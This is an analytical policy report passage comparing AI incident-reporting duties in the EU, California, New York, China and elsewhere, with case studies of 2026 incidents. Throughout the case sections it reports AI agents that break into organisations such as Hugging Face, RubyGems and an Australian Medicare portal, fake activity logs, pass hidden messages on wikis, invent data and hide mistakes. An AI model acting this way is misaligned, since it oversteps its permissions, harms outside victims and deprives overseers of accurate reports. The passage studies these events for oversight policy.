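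Auditors could ask for alert records and internal messages, which may show what a company's engineers knew. This would help auditors tell whether the company hid an incident or was unaware of it, but it might also encourage companies to keep fewer records. A law could require them to keep certain logs, though this would take up storage and somewhat reduce privacy.

### Comparing completeness and timeliness

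The figures do not show whether voluntary or compulsory reporting captures a larger share of cyberattacks. AIS counts indicators, and a single attack can produce thousands of them or none. ENISA's summaries count incidents above a legal threshold. Neither includes an independent count of the attacks it misses. CIRCIA has produced no compulsory reports.

CIRCIA may eventually make a better estimate possible. Researchers can identify some ransom payments on public cryptocurrency ledgers and could check whether companies reported them. CISA could also compare the voluntary reports it receives now with the compulsory ones it receives later, if it keeps the same definitions and the number of attacks stays fairly steady.

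The difference in speed is much clearer. Suppose a company in the EU discovers an intrusion at nine on Monday morning and immediately recognises it as significant. If the company takes part in AIS, its software could send the attacker's internet address to participants in several countries within minutes. NIS2 requires an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a first assessment by nine on Thursday. The final report may come a month later.

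Speed matters more as AI shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, as 35 business groups argued when they asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the 2015 Act. But neither voluntary sharing nor compulsory reporting starts at the moment of intrusion. An attacker may have been inside the network for weeks before either begins, and faster sharing does not shorten that delay.

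Indicators and formal reports also serve different purposes. An indicator lets a company in another country block an attack that is already spreading. It may be useless the next day if the attackers switch to a new address, and it doesn't describe the harm to the first victim. A foreign government can learn from a formal report that its hospitals depend on the same supplier, or that a repair has failed. Officials need this information to organise help and decide which weaknesses to fix, and it is often still useful weeks later.

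Some AI incidents can produce useful indicators. If criminals use a chatbot to prepare an attack, the provider may be able to share their internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files. An AI system's own failure is harder to reduce to an indicator. In the earlier example of an agent that deleted a hospital's configuration files, other hospitals would need to know which agent it was, what it had permission to do and what led to the deletion. An engineer would probably have to investigate before anyone could write that warning, so a machine-speed network could deliver it quickly but could not replace the report.

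## What must AI developers report today, to whom and how fast?

Whether a developer must report an AI failure depends on where it does business, how much computing power it used to train the model, and often how much harm the failure has already caused. As of December 2026, the main legal duties come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, and Chinese rules on cybersecurity and generative AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most capable models. In October 2026, the White House demanded reports from AI companies, though no law required the companies to comply.

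| Instrument | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority in the EU country where it happened | Set by national law | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
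| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As for Article 55 | None of its own | Only as background to a reported incident |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Only some cases of deception by a model |
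| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large AI developers | Largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Largely as in California |
| White House demand | AI companies | "Rogue" behaviour | No deadline in hours | Federal government | None in law | Not specified |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of networks, including AI services | Cybersecurity incident above a set grade | 1 to 4 hours | Internet regulator, police or sector authority | Fines under cybersecurity law | No |
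| China, generative AI rules | Generative AI services open to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | No deadline in hours | "Relevant" authorities | Set by other laws | Attempted misuse can count |

### Europe's duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
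- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The high-risk category covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety part in products such as lifts. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The table shows the maximum time allowed, which can start when the business using the system learns of the incident, and that may be before the provider does. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

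The national authority that receives the report must immediately notify the European Commission, so Article 73 requires both the domestic report and the first step of onward sharing. The article specifies no recipient for incidents outside the EU, so a provider whose hiring software causes harm in Brazil would have no authority to report to under it.

Article 73 does not yet require any reports, because the parts of the Act that decide which systems are high-risk have not taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Makers of medical devices already have to report serious incidents under older product law, whether or not the device contains AI.

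### Applying the same definition to models

Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who breach it.

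Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products, but Article 55 applies it to models, which other companies build into products. If an intruder copies a model from its developer's servers, no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet, so on a literal reading there is no serious incident. But the intruder may be able to remove the model's safeguards and use it for attacks, and governments would want to know before that happened.

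Even when someone is hurt, several organisations may stand between them and the developer. A clinic might use a scheduling tool from a small software firm, which rents the model through a cloud provider. The clinic knows that a patient missed urgent treatment, and the developer knows how the model behaves, but neither may realise that the two are connected.

The Commission has tried to deal with both problems through documents that are not binding. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for a first report:

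- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Developers that sign the Code also agree to look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers to report problems. This should help with cases like the clinic's, though someone still has to suspect the model.

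Under the Code, developers should report much more information than most AI reporting laws require, including the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the probable root cause and what they have done in response. They should also report any related patterns they have noticed, for example in data on near misses. The Commission has published a template for these reports, which should make them easier to compare.

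A developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that does not sign must find another way to comply. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared. A non-signatory could argue that the theft of a model is not a serious incident until someone uses the model to cause harm. Only the EU's courts can make a binding ruling on this.

### California's critical safety incidents

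The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took a different approach and wrote a definition specifically for powerful models. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
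- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

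The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This faster duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and every category of incident except deception requires harm that has already happened. A developer that learns its model is about to endanger people for the first time may therefore have no duty under this law to warn anyone.

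The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved a model in use inside the company. The law doesn't require the developer to say which countries were affected, what caused the incident or whether the danger has passed. The developer may send an update but doesn't have to.

In California, developers of any size must report if their model is above the computing threshold, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. The maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The calculation for cyberattacks in the previous section suggests that a fine this small gives developers little reason to report when disclosure would be expensive, even if the authorities are certain to find out. California reduces the cost of disclosure by exempting the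 reports from public records requests. Europe's fines can be far larger. A developer with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined 3% of it, or €300 million.

The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks when they warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. This part of the law defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do. It covers less powerful models and the theft of weights that leads only to property damage. An employee's job can therefore involve managing incidents that the company has no duty to report.

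### The argument over California's threshold

The bill originally covered more events. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for state legislators, amendments restricted some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. The committee describes these changes as a response to opponents' concerns.

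The threshold became controversial in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into another company, Hugging Face. In August, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. There were no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but the developer is the first to judge whether that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

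State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required developers to report an event within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted in a way no user had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. However, SB 53 also relies on a computing threshold.

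The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain why an AI system breaking into another company should count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Newsom's office said the law was designed to be updated, but the law's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

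In September, Newsom separately asked officials to assess whether that definition should cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently disclosed (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). In November the officials recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom also plans an order to let agencies start preparing for new AI rules before those rules pass. None of this has changed the reporting duty, which only the legislature can change.

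It is hard to tell how well developers are complying with the existing duty. The assembly member who chairs the privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Individual reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027.

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. After the law was signed in December 2025, the state amended it to bring it closer to California's, so developers can mostly use the same definitions in both states. The main difference is that California gives them 15 days to report.

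The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on AI and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

A new White House task force on AI soon took a harder line, telling companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The demand followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

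Complying with the demand is still voluntary in the sense used here, because ignoring it carries no legal penalty. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. One of its leaders is to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards). The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

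A demand like this may still have some force, because large AI companies want government contracts and favourable treatment, and an official can threaten to withhold both without a new law. But "rogue behaviour" has no legal definition, so two companies could interpret it very differently, and an official could apply it selectively against a company they dislike. Trade secrets and admissions of fault in a company's report would also have less protection, since SB 53's confidentiality rule covers only reports to California.

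Older federal guidance is also voluntary. The AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, advises organisations to track incidents and inform the people affected. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that encourages developers to share information about AI-related cyberattacks and weaknesses. Companies and other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), contributed to it. Several bills before Congress would regulate the most advanced models, but none has become law.

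A future federal rule could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to report to California.

### China and countries without a leading developer

China has the shortest deadlines, although it designed them for cybersecurity rather than for AI in particular. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. An AI company whose servers leaked the personal data of more than a million people would have to report within four hours. The rules would not apply if its model gave dangerous medical advice without a security breach. As a form of safe harbour, the authorities can reduce or waive penalties for an operator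 that had taken reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it as required.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also require reports of misuse. If a provider finds a user breaking the law with its service, it must act against the user, keep records and report the matter to the authorities. This duty partly resembles that of banks to report suspicious customers. It also raises a concern because the illegal uses that providers must report can include some political speech, as well as fraud and hacking. The rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

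Most other countries have no leading AI developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, as they stood at the end of July. Most of the reporting duties it identifies come from older rules, such as those for financial firms or online platforms, and apply more to companies that use AI or offer it to the public than to those that develop the models.

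A bank in one of these countries may therefore have to tell its regulator that an AI tool failed, while the foreign company that built the underlying model does not have to tell anyone there. The regulator may then get no explanation of the failure. Schwab and colleagues also looked at rules on risk assessment, testing and prohibited uses, and found that only 22% of the provisions across all four areas were in binding law. This may change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the sample.

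International commitments do not fill the gap. The G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct encourages developers to share information about incidents with each other and with governments, but it is voluntary and sets no deadlines. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

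### Events that fall outside the rules

**Models used only inside a company.** A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, often to write code or run experiments. The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. California's law does apply, and incident reports under it must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could reveal a pattern of near misses, but the law does not require them to list individual events.

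**Models below a computing threshold.** California counts both original and later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning would be covered, but one that reached the same ability with 9 × 10²⁵ in total would not. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover both. Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. The committee that analysed SB 53 acknowledged that computing power may not remain the best measure of danger. Legislators chose a high threshold partly to spare smaller companies, which is reasonable if large models remain the most dangerous.

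**Events that caused no qualifying harm.** In the earlier example of an agent that deleted a hospital's configuration files, California would require no report unless the failure injured or killed someone. In Europe, the duty to report could depend on whether the disruption was "irreversible", so the incident might not qualify if the hospital restored its files from a backup. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the two laws, which found that neither includes a duty to report near misses or a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If criminals used a model to carry out 500 separate thefts of $3 million each, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single theft would come near California's $1 billion threshold.

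None of the rules can make a developer report an event it has not noticed, whether the deadline is 15 days or four hours. Newsom's order refers to AI agents that tried to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

### Should the triggers be narrow?

Supporters of narrow triggers argue that companies need to know when they must report. A company can usually establish whether someone died, and its lawyers can then tell it whether to report. A duty to report any "dangerous" behaviour would require a judgement each time, and a cautious company might report everything or spend weeks seeking advice. Developers also deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, sometimes thousands of times a day. If each instance counted as an incident, the serious cases would be hard to find, much as worthless reports from banks can hide money laundering. Hackers may also try to steal detailed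 reports of weaknesses, so supporters say a government should collect only those it can protect and use.

There is also a political argument for a modest reporting duty. SB 53 became law after legislators narrowed it, while the more demanding SB 1047 did not. A modest duty can establish a reporting office and a routine, and legislators can extend it once they have evidence.

However, a trigger based on harm makes reporting depend on luck. Suppose two agents escape from two companies' tests in the same way. One reaches an empty server, and the other disrupts an ambulance service and a patient dies. The failures have the same cause, but only the second company has to report, and only after a death that a report from the first might have helped prevent. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions for this reason.

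AI developers also seem less likely than banks to file too many reports. Only a few companies train models above these thresholds. If together they caused two cases of serious harm a year, and near misses were 300 times as common (the highest estimate cited earlier), they would file about 600 reports a year, far fewer than NASA receives about aviation in a month. The total would be much higher if every misleading answer counted as a near miss, so this argument works only if "near miss" is defined reasonably strictly.

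*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 adopted part of this. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to read their reports. The public channel uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the mandatory one, so it doesn't collect the less serious events that voluntary aviation systems were designed to catch.

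A law could require developers to report specific events whether or not they have caused harm, such as a model gaining access to another organisation's computers without permission, someone copying the model's weights, or the model disabling the developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke this. Engineers can usually confirm these events from logs, so the developer would be about as certain of them as of a death or injury. The Code of Practice already sets a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. However, a list of events would miss kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, and legislators would have to update it more often than a list of harms.

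## Which AI incidents of 2026 reached governments, and how soon?

In 2026, AI agents from two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened while the companies were training or testing the agents. No one is known to have been killed or injured, so it was often unclear whether any law required a report. How soon governments learned of the incidents therefore depended largely on the developers' judgement.

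OpenAI's cases have the clearest dates. The table lists them in the order they happened, with the one undated case last.

| Incident | Event | OpenAI knew | First known report to a government | OpenAI's role became public | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on RubyGems, a code-sharing site | By 12 May | Unknown | No formal report to the EU by 18 September | 11 September | Unclear in the EU |
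| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Australia | 24 September | Apparently not in Australia |
| Breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | By 21 July | By 8 September, to the EU | 21 July | Disputed in the EU; not in California, according to state officials |
| Use of a German-language wiki as a message board | Unknown | Weeks before it became public, according to Reuters | No report to the EU by 18 September | Early September | Unclear in the EU |

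### Hugging Face

In mid-July, Hugging Face announced that it had had a security incident. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, may have noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI was unaware of it until Hugging Face told it "several weeks later". The delay was probably shorter, because the attack took place in July and a public statement followed on the 21st.

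OpenAI had also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office by 8 September, when Hennis (2026) discussed the report in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The AI Office received it at most 49 days after OpenAI's public statement, and perhaps much sooner. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is unclear from these dates whether OpenAI met that deadline.

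Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act covered this breach but may not cover future ones. Hennis thinks the Act may not have required a report even this time. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports a broader doubt about whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, since the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If it doesn't apply, OpenAI's report was voluntary, and another developer in the same position could legally have chosen not to report.

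The AI Office learned of the breach fairly early, but the report did not give it everything it needed. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story. News of the requests came 85 days after OpenAI's public statement.

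### Two cases that outsiders traced to OpenAI

In early September, four independent researchers reported that AI agents had been leaving messages for each other on disused wikis. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. The article also says that such messages don't clearly fit the Code of Practice's incident categories.

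A week later, three of the same researchers linked OpenAI to an attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code written in the Ruby language. A member of the site's security team had announced the attack on 12 May, and RubyGems had closed registration for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The attacker remained publicly unidentified for 122 days.

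The researchers relied on traces the agents left in public. Many of the uploaded packages had "oai" in their names or their authors' details. The agents also collected the same kinds of files as the wiki agents, in similar ways. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this resemblance the most convincing evidence. Without the wiki case, the researchers would have had much less to compare the RubyGems attack with.

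OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they used it for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' more serious claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. According to Willison, the agents tried to steal access keys through one of these flaws, and RubyGems did not announce a fix for it until 22 July, 71 days after the attack became public. If the researchers are right, a prompt account from OpenAI might have helped RubyGems find the flaw sooner.

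The researchers say OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet. These problems would need different remedies, such as better logs for the first and a penalty for concealment for the second.

A European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the RubyGems attack and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident either. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, since the one breach it did report seems to be the worst of the three.

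The RubyGems case also involved Britain, which is outside the EU. The agents appear to have been collecting public documents from British government websites, including those of a London borough. A report to the AI Office would not automatically have reached the British government.

An early report could also have served as a warning. The RubyGems attack came five weeks before the Medicare breach and about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had traced the RubyGems attack in May, it would have had a reason to watch its agents more closely before the later breaches, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented them. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a similar early warning before the accident at Three Mile Island.

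### The Medicare portal

Australia's case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The dates for the signals directorate and the agency's first contact with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

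| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff read the email. |
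| 15 September | They confirm the weakness. The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute know. |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details. |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the breach from their government. |

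OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. Some accounts say 84, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to review "billions" of earlier training and evaluation runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell Australia. The officials responsible for national cybersecurity and AI learned of the breach nine days after the email reached a government inbox.

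A legal deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email. Under a 15-day limit that began on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A five-day limit would have brought the warning forward by 24 days.

OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Europe's cybersecurity rules address this problem by calling for a brief warning first and an explanation later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had an earlier chance to mention the breach in person, when he met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September. Marles later said that Altman had not brought it up.

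OpenAI added to the delay by writing to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws, and that staff checked once a day. This was probably normal practice for the company. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI staff generally follow the recipient's own procedure for reporting a vulnerability, often by emailing a security team. That suits a researcher who has noticed a weakness in someone else's software. But OpenAI's own agent had already used this weakness to break in, and the government needed to know about the break-in as well as how to repair the portal.

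In the email, OpenAI described the weakness, said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia did not contact the company for 12 days. Even a full and prompt report can lose much of its value if the recipient has no procedure for treating it as urgent.

The government also said the agents might have affected three other official systems, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the late disclosure and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia is planning AI laws for 2027 that may make reporting such incidents compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response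 to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

### Anthropic's models

The AI Office's requests in October also covered a recent Anthropic model that had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during the summer. Anthropic had volunteered some documents about this before the AI Office wrote to it. It isn't clear when the company discovered the access or told the three organisations, so the delays can't be calculated from these facts.

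During a test, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications on a live US State Department website. The affected agency belonged to the same government that had authority over the developer, so a single report to Washington could have notified both the agency and the government overseeing Anthropic. The White House task force's warning about late notification suggests that it thought the news came too slowly, but the length of the delay is unclear.

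Even a domestic case like this can matter to other countries, but no rule required the United States to tell them about it. Many governments accept visa applications online and would have the same interest as the State Department in knowing that a model under test could submit forms to a real site.

### What OpenAI publishes by choice

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such events. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how the company will track, investigate and publish cases where a model behaves in ways people did not intend. The first six cases included agents that invented data, put files on the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes.

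By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than any current law clearly requires. Most of the first six cases would probably not count as critical safety incidents in California or serious incidents in the EU, but they are the kind of early warning that aviation authorities collect. Because the cases are public, governments do not need to pass them on to each other, and the same is true of the pilots' reports that NASA puts online.

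The framework works less well as a warning system. One case in the first batch dated from the end of June and was already 11 weeks old when it was published. OpenAI decides which cases to publish and when, and the framework sets no legal penalty for leaving one out. An affected government might also miss a post on a company website if the post doesn't name it. A breach like the one in Australia still requires a direct message to the right official.

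The number of published cases also doesn't show how many occurred. The rise from six to 19 in a month more likely reflects the company's progress through a backlog than worse behavior by agents. A developer with fewer published cases may search its records less thoroughly.

OpenAI reported more than what others were certain to discover. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI admitted responsibility, so silence would have been risky. But Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's voluntary email, and Australia might otherwise never have known about it. A company concerned only with its short-term interests might have kept quiet. OpenAI may have wanted the weakness repaired, or it may have feared that the breach would come out later and look worse.

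Developers that disclose incidents can still face expensive lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such lawsuits may push developers to prevent breaches, but they may also make developers' lawyers more cautious about volunteering information, especially when no victim has noticed anything.

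### Public incident databases

Governments without a reporting law can use public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a published account of an AI failure, usually a news article. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news articles from around the world and sort the events they describe.

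Editors can notice when two articles describe the same event, but they depend on someone to submit the articles and have limited time to review them. Software can process far more news, but it may count one event twice or misread a vague report. Both approaches can cover countries where no official collects reports of AI incidents, and both are open to everyone.

Neither database can record an incident much sooner than the press reports it. The RubyGems attack was in the news in May, but an editor or a program reading those stories had no good reason to classify it as an AI incident until September. The Medicare breach became public 14 days after OpenAI's email, so a news-based database would have alerted other governments at least two weeks after Australia's own agency received the warning. The databases would miss any breach that the developer reported confidentially and nobody leaked.

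They can help more with spotting patterns. An analyst who had the wiki and RubyGems cases side by side might notice the resemblance that the researchers found, and might recognise a third case more quickly. The analyst would need details about what the agents did and which systems they reached, which news stories often leave out.

### Deciding which incidents deserve attention

Once a report or news story arrives, someone has to decide whether to act on it. Arcadia Impact, a London-based AI safety organisation, tested this step on paper by applying eight criteria to ten incidents. Under those criteria, five incidents would be escalated, two would prompt an alert and three would be discarded.

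Ten incidents are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they had been a random sample, the criteria could plausibly discard anywhere from 7% to 65% of all incidents. The desk exercise also gives little evidence about speed, because the assessors can work from a written account of each incident, with no queue of other reports and no company lawyer delaying an answer.

In the Australian case, Services Australia started with only a short email, sent to a public inbox, about a "security vulnerability". Its staff spent several days confirming that the weakness was real before national officials heard about it. Good criteria might have told staff to escalate the report at once, but only after someone had opened the email and understood that an AI agent had already broken in. A more realistic exercise would send officials incomplete messages without notice and measure how long the messages took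 to reach the right person.

### How complete are the known reports?

Euractiv discusses three OpenAI incidents, one of which the company had formally reported to the AI Office. Three incidents are too few to estimate what share of their incidents developers report. Even if the three were a random sample of all relevant incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

They are also far from a random sample, because Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed the attacks on them, and the wiki agents left their messages in public. Incidents that leave no visible trace are less likely to become known, and probably less likely to reach a regulator. Some reports may also be missing from the public record. California keeps individual reports confidential, and OpenAI said in September that it was working with "dozens" of regulators worldwide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI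 Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Some governments may therefore have learned of these events earlier than the published dates suggest.

The measured delays are probably too short because, like the figures for disease outbreaks, they leave out cases that are still hidden. Outsiders took 122 days to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. If a similar attack on 10 August took as long to trace, its cause would still have been unknown on 5 December.

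Even if the total number of incidents is unknown, a few cases can show that a particular failure happens. OpenAI did not notice for weeks that its agents had broken into a foreign government's system, and it then waited about a month to tell that government. Outside researchers identified OpenAI's part in the RubyGems attack before the AI Office had received any formal report of it.

Estimating that total would require an independent count of a developer's agent runs, like the one inspectors made in American hospitals. Serious breaches may be rare among billions of runs, so an auditor would need to sample suspicious runs more heavily and correct the estimate for this. A developer can search its records on this scale, as the review that uncovered the Medicare breach showed, but an outside auditor would need access to them.

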